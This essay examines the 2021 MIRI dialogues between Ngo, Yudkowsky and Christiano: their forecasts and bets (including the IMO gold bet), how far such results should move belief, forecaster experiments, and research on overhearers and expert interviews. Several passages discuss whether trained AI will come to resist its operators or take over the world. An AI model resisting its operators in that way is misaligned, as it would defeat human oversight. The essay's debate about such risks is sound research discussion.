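Yudkowsky later said much the same. He thought Ngo should stop asking whether the abstraction is powerful and instead ask how we know that a real system ends up close to it. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few artificial settings. He could imagine someone applying fluid dynamics to the economy, since money flows and markets can be turbulent. That theory would be too vague to be wrong. He wanted advance predictions because they help separate a definite idea from an evocative metaphor. This is a better reason than the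 one he gave in September, and it doesn't depend on how deep the theory is.

One reader of the log supplied a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A, but this uses energy, so a bacterium should not run both reactions at once. Expected utility theory extends this prediction to a whole network of reactions. It should be possible to give every chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The reader had seen no experiments on this. He expected most exceptions to serve some purpose that biologists had missed, and said that an exception with no such purpose would count heavily against the theory.

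Ngo welcomed this and thought collecting more such examples was among the most promising ways to close the gap. But if the prediction came true, it would mainly show that evolution produces cells that use resources efficiently. A bacterium can use its resources consistently without planning, so the result would be little evidence of whether an AI trained on mathematics will come to resist its operators.

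Yudkowsky did make one prediction about AI itself. He said a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply them to decide how to divide limited resources. Nobody had such a network to examine in 2021, but researchers can now test the prediction on systems that solve novel problems.

### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky found so little to bet on

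Christiano seems a better opponent for this purpose, because he and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI will progress, and anyone can watch that progress. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thinks existing methods will gradually and predictably have more impact as they are steadily scaled up over decades. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build AGI yet, and that once somebody finds out, AI will go very quickly from modest abilities to being able to save or destroy the world.

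In early November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. By one outside estimate, the best comparable version of MuZero, a program by Google's DeepMind, would need about four times as much play to do as well. Yudkowsky thought so large a jump, if real, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view. Christiano was barely surprised, because few people had worked on learning Atari from so little play and it was worth little money. He expects smooth progress where many people are trying hard, and he expects many people to try hard wherever there is a lot to gain.

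Yudkowsky had failed the answer-prediction test for Christiano's view. He partly blamed Christiano for not saying often enough which concrete events would fit it. He said that whenever he proposed an event, he heard that today's world was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. Christiano said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. He would have been truly surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be the missing ingredient for useful robots.

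Yudkowsky admitted that it was no easier to get specific predictions from him, because he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable. Someone who spreads his probability over many outcomes is seldom very surprised by what happens, but he also seldom gets much credit for predicting it. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in AI and expected to do better in practically any category.

They tried making predictions about machine translation. Yudkowsky asked whether, in 2024, he could hire an artist who spoke no English and converse with them almost seamlessly. Christiano's middle guess was a translator about as good as a better-than-average bilingual who listens and then types as fast as possible, but not yet built into ordinary video calls. He guessed that Google would lead and that the business would make little money. Yudkowsky agreed about the money, but they differed over who might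 get there and how. Yudkowsky thought that few people were exploring new ideas in the field and that a good one could come from anywhere, while Christiano expected a big language model, more data and some dull engineering. Neither put a number on this difference.

Yudkowsky then suggested that they find a disagreement about the past instead, since they could check what had happened. He argued that one species had won the contest for intelligence outright, which looked more like his story than Christiano's. Christiano granted the resemblance but thought it meant little, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, and species cannot pool money or hire each other's engineers. Yudkowsky also said that Christiano's view, as he modeled it, made wrong predictions about the software industry of 1980 to 2000. Christiano answered that he had mostly given up on getting Yudkowsky to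 understand the view and would rather make predictions.

Past data can be more orderly than these analogies. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman sided with Christiano about progress curves, partly because the research group AI Impacts had searched many historical datasets for big jumps. He called nuclear weapons an extreme case, but said scores in games and on fixed tests of software had risen quite continuously. Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, each year from 1980 to 2015. Such records fairly test a claim about smoothness. But Yudkowsky fears what happens when AI reaches some level it has never reached, and a smooth score up to that point doesn't rule out a sudden change in what the AI can do.

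### The Olympiad forecast

They did find one difference, over whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the hardest contest for secondary-school students. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before the contest had to be able to win a gold medal within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability of this at less than 8 per cent. Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that an AI would solve the hardest problem (defined in advance as usually the sixth) in any of those years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

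Christiano and Yudkowsky put little thought into these numbers. Christiano had competed in the Olympiad in 2008, and from memory he first put the chance of gold below 4 per cent. He doubled that after looking through past problems and finding that four correct solutions out of six are sometimes enough. Yudkowsky had seen a public forecast of about 8 per cent on the website Metaculus, thought it absurdly low, and doubled it.

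In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, as Willison reported. Google's system also reached gold. The deadline caused some confusion because both men first spoke of the end of 2025. In the rules reproduced on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a public betting page, Christiano said he preferred the stricter version, in which the AI had to exist before the contest. He later confirmed that an AI had won gold, so the page paid out to those who had bet on it. The terms did not cover the 2026 Olympiad.

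Yudkowsky therefore won, but on a noisy measure. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five problems the new systems solved were all significantly easier than the hardest one Google's earlier program AlphaProof had solved. They failed the sixth, which was much harder. So in 2025 the systems reached gold, which Christiano had thought unlikely, without solving the hardest problem, which he had thought even less likely.

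A former silver medallist had warned him in 2022 that, in a year with the right mix of problems, a specialised program might score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem. In 2025 the score was exactly 35, though it came from a language model. The unsolved problem was only one from a single year, and AI has become much better at mathematics since.

The forum post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that anyone could have foreseen the gold medal by extending a trend. METR is an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. If the post is right, Christiano's usual method of extending trends would have been more accurate than his own forecast. One reader objected that METR's trend came from software tasks and need not carry over to Olympiad problems, and doubted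 predictions made after the event. Christiano himself had said in 2022 that theorem-proving offered almost no trend to extend.

### How far one result should move a reader

The two probabilities tell us how much the gold medal favours Yudkowsky. Take a reader's odds on his view against Christiano's before the contest, and multiply them by how much likelier he made the result:

new odds = old odds × 0.16 / 0.08 = old odds × 2

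A reader who thought the two views equally likely should move from 50 to 67 per cent on Yudkowsky's, and one who started at 10 per cent should move to 18. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.84/0.92, or about 0.91, and the first reader would have dropped from 50 to 48 per cent. Christiano said the gold was worth "1 bit of epistemic credit" to Yudkowsky, meaning one doubling of the odds, and that no gold would have been worth about an eighth of a bit to Christiano himself.

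He also said in advance how he would change his mind. The probability he gave to AI transforming the economy by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 per cent, which doubles the odds. The probability he gave to an abrupt takeoff might rise from 30 to 50 per cent, which slightly more than doubles them.

Some readers thought even this was too much. One would have multiplied the odds by only 1.05, because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. The calculation treats 16 and 8 per cent as what the two views imply, but they were quick guesses about a field in which Christiano said he had never worked. If he had kept his first figure of 4 per cent, the same event would have counted for twice as much. By the same calculation, another commenter, who gave 30 per cent on a hunch, would deserve more credit than Yudkowsky. Someone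 else thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a figure above 16 per cent, so the result may favour their sense of the field more than any theory of Yudkowsky's.

It also takes a long time to tell from bets like this which of two people forecasts better. Even if 16 per cent was exactly right, Yudkowsky would have lost 84 of every 100 such bets, and each loss would have slightly lowered the odds in his favour. On average, those odds would grow by only about a twentieth of a doubling per bet, so they would take around 130 independent bets to reach 100 to 1.

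The gold medal is also hardly evidence for or against the intuition he had tried to give Ngo. Both men thought superb theorem-provers could exist before the world ends, so neither view of consequentialism made an Olympiad medal much likelier than the other did. Christiano said that the bet tested one intuition about theorem-proving and had little to do with deep facts about intelligence. One reader complained that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

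### Other forecasts in the logs

Few of the other statements in the logs include numbers, and most are hedged. Yudkowsky said conversational companions would not surprise him, and companies now sell them, so he was right not to rule them out. But Ngo had thought that answer too modest, so the outcome doesn't help decide between their views.

Yudkowsky said that he did not necessarily expect self-driving cars before the end of the world. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but this does not contradict him, because he said "necessarily". Christiano was easier to check because he gave probabilities. In November 2021 he gave Tesla a one in three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If it did not, he gave its rival Waymo a 10 per cent chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. Tesla's drivers still had to pay attention in 2024, and Waymo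 was in only a few cities. Christiano had thought both outcomes more likely than not, which is mildly to his credit.

Yudkowsky also expected no great change in GDP before AI becomes lethal. He thought some events were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano did not expect that much spending on one model before the dangerous period either. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano offered a milder version of the growth prediction, giving a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent at some time before 2045. Four such years would enlarge the economy by at least 46 per cent, whereas doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. World growth has stayed far below either rate, as both men would have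 expected by 2026. Christiano saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

Yudkowsky's doubts about language models are more awkward for him. He told Ngo that one could accept that memorising more patterns requires some understanding and still doubt that "exactly GPT-like architectures" would ever generalise as deeply as people do. The language models of 2026 are far more capable than his description of GPT-3 as a mass of shallow patterns would have led most readers to expect, which favours Ngo's idea of a continuum. But developers now also train them heavily by reward on problems with checkable answers, and let them reason at length and use tools, so people can disagree about whether they are still "exactly GPT-like".

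When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to GPT-3 in their last session, Yudkowsky counted it as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. Three weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had said that people use the lack of a good enough advance prediction as an excuse to reject ideas. The two positions are compatible, since a theory can have other evidence. But he evidently found advance predictions useful when judging an intuition he did not share, and Ngo had asked for one when he was in the same position.

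Ngo expected superhuman mathematics, programming and science well before the agents he feared most, which learn by pursuing long-term goals in rich environments. He was right that mathematics and programming would come early, but he seems to have been less right about the gap, because developers soon had the same models working as agents on long tasks with little supervision. In his favour, much of their training still consists of bounded tasks, which he had listed separately and thought safer. Yudkowsky had disagreed with one of Ngo's reasons for expecting a delay, saying it would not be hard to build environments challenging enough for smarter AIs.

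Ngo also thought that if an AI trained only to answer questions reached human level at that, getting it to match people at practical tasks would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than like teaching an adult a new subject. Barnes doubted the comparison, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her to have much more in common than chimpanzee life and science. The quick arrival of agents seems to support Barnes's view, but Ngo had specified that the AI must not get special training for the practical tasks, and developers gave their models plenty.

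Both men were careful, which makes their predictions hard to score. Ngo tried to fix this in one case. He thought AI might pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, while still far from AGI. Yudkowsky said this could be true only of restricted versions. Ngo then proposed specifying the judge's competence, the competence of the people the AI imitates, and the number of hours the judge spends preparing, and asked for the highest figures an AI could plausibly beat before the world ends. Later readers could have checked a forecast in that form.

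### An experiment with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with more people and a fixed procedure. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group were all specialists in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events in the short term. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

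The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Its *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the project's data and code, includes each participant's forecasts conditional on each crux. This improves on the chat logs because participants had to say in advance how an event would change their beliefs. Christiano did so for the Olympiad, but Ngo and Yudkowsky never did for consequentialism.

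The groups still disagreed after many hours of argument. Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the project, concluded that a lack of information or exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, since the participants had plenty of both. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers in its subtitle to the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The arithmetic of the Olympiad bet helps explain why a good crux might close so little of the gap. Suppose something happens that both groups agree is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The worried group should raise its estimate of catastrophe from 20 to 33 per cent, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.12 to 0.24 per cent. Both groups have doubled their odds, but they are now further apart in percentage points. It would take nearly eight doublings to bring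 a sceptic from 0.12 to 20 per cent.

These probabilities measure only changes in belief, so they cannot show whether any superforecaster learned to use a specialist's intuition but still stayed at 0.12 per cent.

On 14 September Yudkowsky had praised political superforecasters for making well-calibrated predictions about murky matters, often without any clearly stated theory. Their record in politics might lead readers to side with the sceptics, but it may not carry over to AI. The institute had run an earlier tournament in 2022. According to a secondary account, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given an average chance of only 9.7 per cent to results on AI tests that had since occurred. Specialists had underestimated progress too. That is a reason to trust the sceptics less about how fast AI improves,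 though they could be wrong about the speed and still be right that the systems will do as they are told.

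## What readers and listeners get from overhearing

People who read the logs are overhearers. Unlike Ngo, they can't stop Yudkowsky to ask what he meant, and nobody checks that they have understood. Ngo learned the broad outline of Yudkowsky's view but showed little sign that he could use the intuition behind it, so it would be surprising if people who only read the exchange got further. But overhearing has some advantages, and psychologists have measured a few of them.

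### Talk fitted to someone else

Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that, with each remark, people in conversation try to establish that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. In an example from Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in communication* (1991), Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles just before the last word. She repeats "have a car?" to check, and waits for him to say yes before answering that they don't. Listeners also help with the wording. In an example from Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), a listener asks whether the speaker means the small metal thing shaped like an L.

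Readers of the logs get only the clarifications that the speakers happened to need. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discovered that they meant different things by "miracle", readers who had made Ngo's mistake could correct it too. Readers who had misunderstood some other word got no such help and may never notice their mistake.

Speakers also leave out whatever they think their listener already knows. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, imagine someone pointing at an empty chair and saying "That woman is named Veronica". This makes sense only to people who saw her sitting there. Similarly, Ngo said in the first few minutes that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult, so Yudkowsky didn't need to persuade him. A reader who doubts this will find hours of argument about what follows from it, but much less about why the two men agreed.

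### Overhearers and addressees

In 1989 the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how much taking part in a conversation matters. One person described twelve tangrams, abstract figures that look vaguely like people or animals, so that a partner could put a matching set in the right order. The pair repeated the task several times. A third person heard everything and tried to arrange a set too, but couldn't speak. Researchers like tangrams, according to the review *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, because partners have no ready way of referring to them and must agree on one.

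The partners did better than the overhearers, although both heard the same words. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006), a doctoral thesis that built on this work, explains that this is partly because the speaker moves on once the partner has found the right figure, whether or not the overhearer has. Letting overhearers stop and restart a recording did not help. *Addressee Backchannels Can Bias Third-Party Memory and Judgment* (Tolins and Fox Tree, 2015) points out that overhearers also did worse if they started listening after the pair had settled on their expressions.

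Much like the overhearer with the recording, someone reading the logs can go over a passage as often as they like but can't tell from the text whether they have understood it.

In Catchpole's own experiments, people who could talk freely with the speaker identified 81 per cent of the figures correctly, while people who heard recordings of those conversations identified 63 per cent. When the speaker got no replies, the rates were 71 and 59 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the larger gap is uncertain, because few people took part, and the overhearers heard several speakers in a jumbled order and had no partner relying on them.

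The gap also appears when people talk about things other than odd shapes. Catchpole describes an older study in which one person recounted a film to another while a third listened in. The people who had taken part in the conversation tended to do better than the overhearers at retelling the plot and answering questions about it.

Overhearers may also remember less. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, 60 participants recalled 60 conversations, and after a brief delay the overhearers recalled significantly less than those who had taken part. This is probably a bigger problem for listeners to the MIRI series than for readers, because the audio lasts about 14 hours and a listener who forgets how Yudkowsky used a word on the first evening can't easily look it up. The audio also adds a tone of voice that the speakers never used, since they typed their arguments.

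### When overhearing beats being told

Few readers could have talked to Yudkowsky themselves. Their realistic alternative was an essay addressed to everybody, so it is more useful to compare overhearing a conversation with reading a monologue. There is no reason to think overhearing is hopeless. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on computer models of dialogue, notes that Clark himself considered most people in language experiments to be overhearers, since they can't reply to what they hear.

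In 1999 the psychologist Jean Fox Tree compared overhearing a monologue with overhearing a conversation, again using tangrams. Overhearers chose the right figure more often after hearing a conversation. According to Catchpole, either result would have been easy to explain. Speakers who know that nobody can question them might describe things more fully and in better order, but a conversation offers a second person's way of seeing the figure.

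Catchpole repeated the experiment with 72 students. Each heard 12 recorded descriptions and, after every one, chose a figure from 20 on a screen, so guessing would have been right 5 per cent of the time. Some speakers had received no replies. Others had talked with a partner, and Catchpole played some of those recordings whole and others with the partner's words cut out. She also varied whether the speaker was describing the figure for the first, second or eighth time. The table gives the percentage of figures that the students identified correctly.

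| Time the speaker had described the figure | No replies | Conversation, partner's words cut out | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | 53 | 64 |
| Second | 45 | 54 | 54 |
| Eighth | 32 | 46 | 47 |

The bottom row is surprising because overhearers did better with the short descriptions from speakers whose partners replied than with the longer ones from speakers who got no replies. By the eighth time, the partner said only about one word, and the speaker's description had shrunk to fewer than seven words, against nearly 18 for speakers who got no replies. One figure began as something that "looks a bit like a duck" and ended as "Chicken". Hearing a partner's questions can't explain the overhearers' better results, because there were hardly any questions left. Catchpole thinks the most likely explanation is that a description that has had to make sense to one other person has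 a better chance of making sense to a stranger.

If she is right, Ngo helped readers by being hard to satisfy. Readers can see in the logs which of Yudkowsky's explanations failed with Ngo and which made some progress. For example, Ngo thought "nonwet water" illustrated Yudkowsky's point well, so someone explaining consequentialism to strangers might start with it. But the tangram pairs ended up with a description that worked, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky were still trying new explanations when they stopped, so readers mostly overhear first attempts.

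The advantage of conversation isn't reliable either. Catchpole found no real difference in a later experiment with 24 students and 24 figures to choose from, where overhearers were right 62 per cent of the time after a conversation and 59 per cent after a monologue. She suggests that speakers may have taken more care, even without replies, because they knew their partners faced a harder choice, though the time they took doesn't support this. A carefully written essay might therefore work as well for readers as a transcript.

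### Watching someone else learn

Recorded tutorials are closer to the logs, because the viewer watches one person try to change how another thinks. Derek Muller and colleagues made several physics videos on the same topic. Some students watched a clear presentation of the correct physics. Others watched a tutor talk with a student who voiced common mistakes, and they did better on a test afterwards. A clear lecture seems to let viewers believe they already knew the material, while hearing a mistake they would have made themselves forces them to think. The conversation may not be essential, because in one of these studies, students who watched a lecturer state and refute the mistakes also did better than those who watched the plain lecture.

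Michelene Chi and colleagues showed students a recording of a tutor helping someone else with physics problems. Pairs of students who worked on the problems together as they watched learned to solve them about as well as the students the tutor had taught in person.

The 2021 logs are useful for some of the same reasons as these recordings. Ngo's replies were unscripted, and he raised objections that many readers would have raised. If Yudkowsky is right, some of those objections were also the kind of mistake that is worth watching someone correct.

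But a physics tutor knows the answer, and the viewer knows she does. In the logs, Yudkowsky and Ngo each think the other is wrong, so a reader who treats Yudkowsky as the tutor can learn the wrong lesson. When Yudkowsky compared Ngo's proposal to a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part, he was correcting a view that Ngo had already said he did not hold. A reader might remember this as the correction of a beginner's error, when much of the error was Yudkowsky's misreading of Ngo.

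The logs also give readers nothing to do. But when Yudkowsky asks Ngo to predict his next point, as he sometimes does, a reader can stop and write down a guess before reading on. Two readers could compare their guesses first, much as Chi's pairs worked together. This would test only whether they can predict Yudkowsky's answers, but they would at least find out when they had been agreeing without understanding.

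Overhearers can also absorb other people's reactions along with the argument. Tolins and Fox Tree showed 60 students a video of a woman describing her friend Katie in ambiguous terms, so that Katie might be thrifty or stingy, persistent or stubborn. All the students saw the same footage of the woman, but half saw a listener smile and nod at the description, and half saw him frown and roll his eyes.

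The students later wrote down what they remembered, and judges rated these accounts from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). The average was 1.16 for students who had seen the friendly listener and 0.10 for the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Students also thought the woman liked Katie more when her listener smiled. In further experiments, the effect on memory persisted when students believed the listener already knew Katie, but disappeared when they thought he didn't know her.

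Readers of a chat log can't see anyone smile or frown, but they can see Yudkowsky respond to Soares's laser analogy with "GOOD ANALOGY" and Tallinn call a summary excellent. If reactions from people who seem to know the subject have the same effect here, some readers will remember an argument as better than they would have judged it alone. People may be more careful with an argument about AI than with gossip about Katie, but a transcript could still change their beliefs this way without giving them the intuition.

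### Readers who joined in

Some readers did not remain overhearers for long. MIRI posted the logs on forums where anyone could comment.

One reader was puzzled by the idea in Soares's summary that consequentialists "funnel history" towards an outcome. History happens only one way, so the reader wondered what they narrow down, perhaps the futures that an onlooker thinks possible or the ones that the system itself considers. Bensinger gave the example of a literal funnel. If you find water in a narrow-necked bottle and none spilled around it, you may suspect that someone used a funnel, even though events could in some sense have gone no other way. Yudkowsky compared the puzzle to one in thermodynamics, where a system can have high entropy despite being in one particular state.

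The reader, still somewhat confused, offered a restatement and asked how it sounded. In it, an "outcome pump" is anything that reliably brings about an outcome, and a "consequentialist" is a system that works by choosing actions for their expected results. MIRI's substantial claim would then be that only consequentialists can be outcome pumps, although fires and black holes look like counterexamples.

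Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget about consequentialists in that sense and think only about powerful outcome pumps. He advised, "Understand the work before understanding the engines". His interlocutor replied that physics may have developed the other way round, with people arriving at the general idea of work by thinking about many particular engines, which served as their homework.

The reader got an answer to their own confusion here, which the log could not provide. The restatement was also clearer than many in the log, because it made a definite claim and named things that might refute it. But Yudkowsky responded to it much as he had to Ngo's attempts. He proposed a different starting point and never said whether he would accept the claim. The reply about engines was a good one, and it used his belief in exercises as an argument against his own advice.

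Explicit arguments gave readers less trouble. Overhearers can also question a premise that the speakers share and so have little reason to argue about. Yudkowsky had accepted Ngo's point about how little knowledge genes carry, so neither examined it. One reader thanked Ngo for an argument they had not heard before. Another objected that most of the genome is junk, which suggests that its size was never the constraint and that evolution could have passed on more knowledge if that had been useful. Someone else replied that junk needs no maintenance, whereas a longer working genome picks up more mutations in each generation that natural selection has to remove.

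The reader who thanked Ngo also applied Yudkowsky's claims to new cases. Yudkowsky had said that every output of an AI has effects in the world. The reader pointed out that this is also true of a Pac-Man program, whose best strategies are harmless, and concluded that what matters is when an AI's thinking moves into an area that puts people in its way. This is a sensible use of the idea, and the reader assumed Yudkowsky was already aware of the point.

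The same reader called Yudkowsky's argument about the bias in Ngo's estimates a valid point and was "updating a little", but could not see how to arrive at a model in which pushing problem-solving ability too far leads to taking over the world. By the reader's own account, then, the argument shifted a belief slightly without conveying the way of thinking behind it.

### A frustrated reader and a convinced one

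An outside reader of the MIRI conversations wrote in wiki notes that the 14 September session was frustrating and "jerky" because it spent too long on how to argue and too little on AI. The reader also found it hard to tell why Ngo asked his questions, since he rarely gave his own opinion. The reader liked Soares's moderation and wanted more of it.

The notes nevertheless describe Yudkowsky's position carefully, where a less attentive reader would have written that he thinks a long period of AI that is not yet scary is impossible. According to the notes, he would be surprised by such a period but knows of no single principle that rules it out. He thinks several smaller things would have to go differently from what he expects for it to happen.

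The same reader had more trouble with Ngo's written case for optimism, even though Ngo had composed it alone and without time pressure. It seemed to the reader a "meandering sequence of points", and working out the argument took several rereadings. According to the reader's notes, the argument is that AGI is hard to build, which leaves time for narrower AI to cause enough visible trouble to persuade the US and China to stop everyone outside a joint project. The reader admitted to having inferred parts of this and still being unsure. The notes' version also leaves out Ngo's own conclusion that he had been too optimistic about governments.

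Ngo was writing for people who had just spent three long sessions with him and already knew what he was arguing against. The outside reader was like someone who hears about Veronica after she has left the room. Nobody asked Ngo whether he accepted the reconstruction, so we can't say how well it passed the restatement test.

A very different reader had helped edit an early version of the first log. Writing 18 to 20 months after first seeing it, this reader thought it might be the best of the dialogues, agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments, and was glad to see so many of the important ones in one place. But the nature of the argument seemed "kind of closed off" to this reader. People who believe it find it much harder to make progress on alignment, and much of what is called alignment stops feeling real to them. Many people in the field also have jobs and funding that depend on the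 arguments being false.

The reader also described a serious personal mistake. For about two years they had been investing in a community whose plans assume that the problem is easier than these arguments imply. They thought they might have avoided this by engaging more closely with the dialogues or discussing them more. They wished Yudkowsky had debated what to do next with someone who shares his premises, such as Soares, instead of explaining again why some proposal fails.

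This case is hard to count as a success or a failure for the logs. The reader could restate the arguments and believed them, but didn't apply them to the plans they encountered. They resemble Feynman's students, who knew the rule about reflected light but didn't think to apply it to light reflected from the sea. On that view, the reader agreed with the arguments long before they could use them, if they ever could. But the reader had another explanation, that a field full of people with careers to protect can't easily act on such arguments. Someone can see that a plan rests on a false assumption and still go along with it because everyone else does.

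All of this evidence comes from people who chose to comment, so it leaves out readers who gave up after the first hour and those who understood everything and had nothing to add. Most commenters on these forums already knew the vocabulary, and one had worked on the text. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers were better at finding flaws in a new safety proposal after reading the logs than before. The reactions can show that some readers followed particular arguments, but not what proportion did.

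### What a summary leaves out

Far more people will read a paragraph about the logs than will spend 14 hours on them. Yudkowsky expected this, and in November 2021 he added a note asking people not to describe anything he said as his "main idea" or "key point". He suggested writing "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and calling his "main scenario" a hypothetical that he sketched in a conversation in September 2021. He put the request at the top because requests further down had not worked.

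Yudkowsky's reason was that people get stuck in different places, and what he says depends on where. He used to spend his time arguing that superintelligence is possible and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Most people he argued with in 2021 had accepted those points and were stuck on something else. A summary that calls consequentialism his main idea is therefore mistaken, because he focused on it in response to Ngo's difficulty. He added that his wording describes what he said, while people who use the usual wording are guessing at what he thinks, often wrongly.

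The request is reasonable, but it makes summaries harder to write and less useful to read. A summary leaves most things out, so its writer must decide which points matter most. Ngo had this difficulty when he summarized the sessions for Yudkowsky. A writer who only lists replies in order avoids misreporting what Yudkowsky considers central, but leaves readers to work out how the replies fit together, with less information than the writer had.

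Summaries also drop the failed attempts. According to the wiki notes, Ngo "goes on and on about advance predictions and such", which fairly describes how the session felt. But someone who reads only the notes won't learn that he wanted a way to tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor, and will probably think he was being stubborn. Yudkowsky loses as much when a summary keeps his conclusion about consequentialism but omits the examples of the cat, the cars and the laser, which he offered because a definition had not been enough.

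Catchpole's bottom row suggests that readers who start at the end of a dialogue understand less. Even with conversations, overhearers who heard only the eighth description were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who heard the first. The name "chicken" works well for people who were there when the same figure was called a duck. "Nonwet water" and "pivotal act" are similar shorthand in the logs, and readers who get these phrases from a summary, without the conversations behind them, can repeat them but may not understand them.

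Yudkowsky complained that readers of his earlier essays had taken from them "a vague spirit of how to reason" and not the principles. He saw this as a failure, but by the definition of an intuition it need not be one. A reader who can spot faulty reasoning in a case the essays never mentioned has learned something usable, even if they can't name the principle. Feynman's students, by contrast, could recite the principle but not use it.

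The value of the vague spirit readers pick up from Yudkowsky depends on what it lets them do. If they picked up only his vocabulary and confidence, they learned to sound like him without gaining any intuition. One forum comment suggests how to tell the difference. When Yudkowsky cited the way human mathematicians reuse older abilities, the reader who brought up Pac-Man asked, "Could we have observed it any other way?" Asking whether the evidence would have looked the same anyway is a good habit of reasoning, and the reader could apply it to a new case, against Yudkowsky, without citing a rule.

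## Interviews and podcasts

Readers of the logs depend on the questions Ngo happened to ask, and Ngo was partly trying to find out whether Yudkowsky was right. An interviewer who only wants to know how Yudkowsky thinks can set aside whether he is right for a few hours, and ask what he notices when he reads a safety proposal and when he first began to notice it.

### Drawing out what an expert knows

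Psychologists have a family of procedures for this kind of questioning, called cognitive task analysis. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019), in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, mention more than 100 versions. One of the most common is the critical decision method, an interview about a single event that the expert lived through. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, used it with ten specialists in infectious disease, who had 18.5 years of experience on average. The interview has four steps:

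1. The expert chooses a real and difficult case, and tells it from beginning to end.
2. The interviewer goes back over the story to get the order of events straight, marks the points where the expert made a decision, and asks what they were trying to achieve at each one.
3. The interviewer probes those points for detail. The specialists had to describe their gut feelings, and explain how they knew things that had suddenly occurred to them.
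4. The interviewer changes the facts. For example, what would the doctor have done if the patient had caught a different pathogen?

The method starts with a real case because people answer general questions in general terms. Doctors asked how they diagnose infections may offer a theory of diagnosis that could be as wrong as a cyclist's theory of balance. One specialist, when asked about a particular patient, recalled suspecting brucellosis, which he had never seen before, although tuberculosis was the more common explanation. An interviewer can then ask what about this patient pointed to the rarer disease.

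An interviewer could do the same with an alignment researcher by asking about the last time they read a safety proposal and felt sure it would fail. The interviewer could then ask which paragraph first made them doubt it, and whether they would still object if the AI only proved theorems or if people checked every step of its plan. When one of these changes reverses the researcher's verdict, listeners learn where the intuition applies, which they might not have learned from a definition.

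Ngo asked many questions of the fourth kind. With his planner for hypothetical situations, he changed one fact about a dangerous AI and asked whether it was still dangerous. But he and Yudkowsky had no shared case to vary, so they argued about what sort of example each new one was. The nearest thing to a real incident in their sessions was Yudkowsky's unpublished time-travel story. He explained what he had learned from writing it, but nobody asked what he had believed when he was halfway through.

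### How much experts leave out

Surgeons often teach by demonstrating and explaining. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps they had compiled with help from three other surgeons.

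When teaching, the surgeons left out 51 per cent of the actions, 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. In later interviews, they described 20 of the 46 steps from memory and 31 after the interviewer prompted them. Good questions helped a lot, but the surgeons still left out a third of the steps.

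The sample is only three surgeons, and some of the missing steps may be ones they do differently from the colleagues who supplied the list. Still, they left out many of the decisions, which matters for alignment because a listener who has to judge new cases needs those most.

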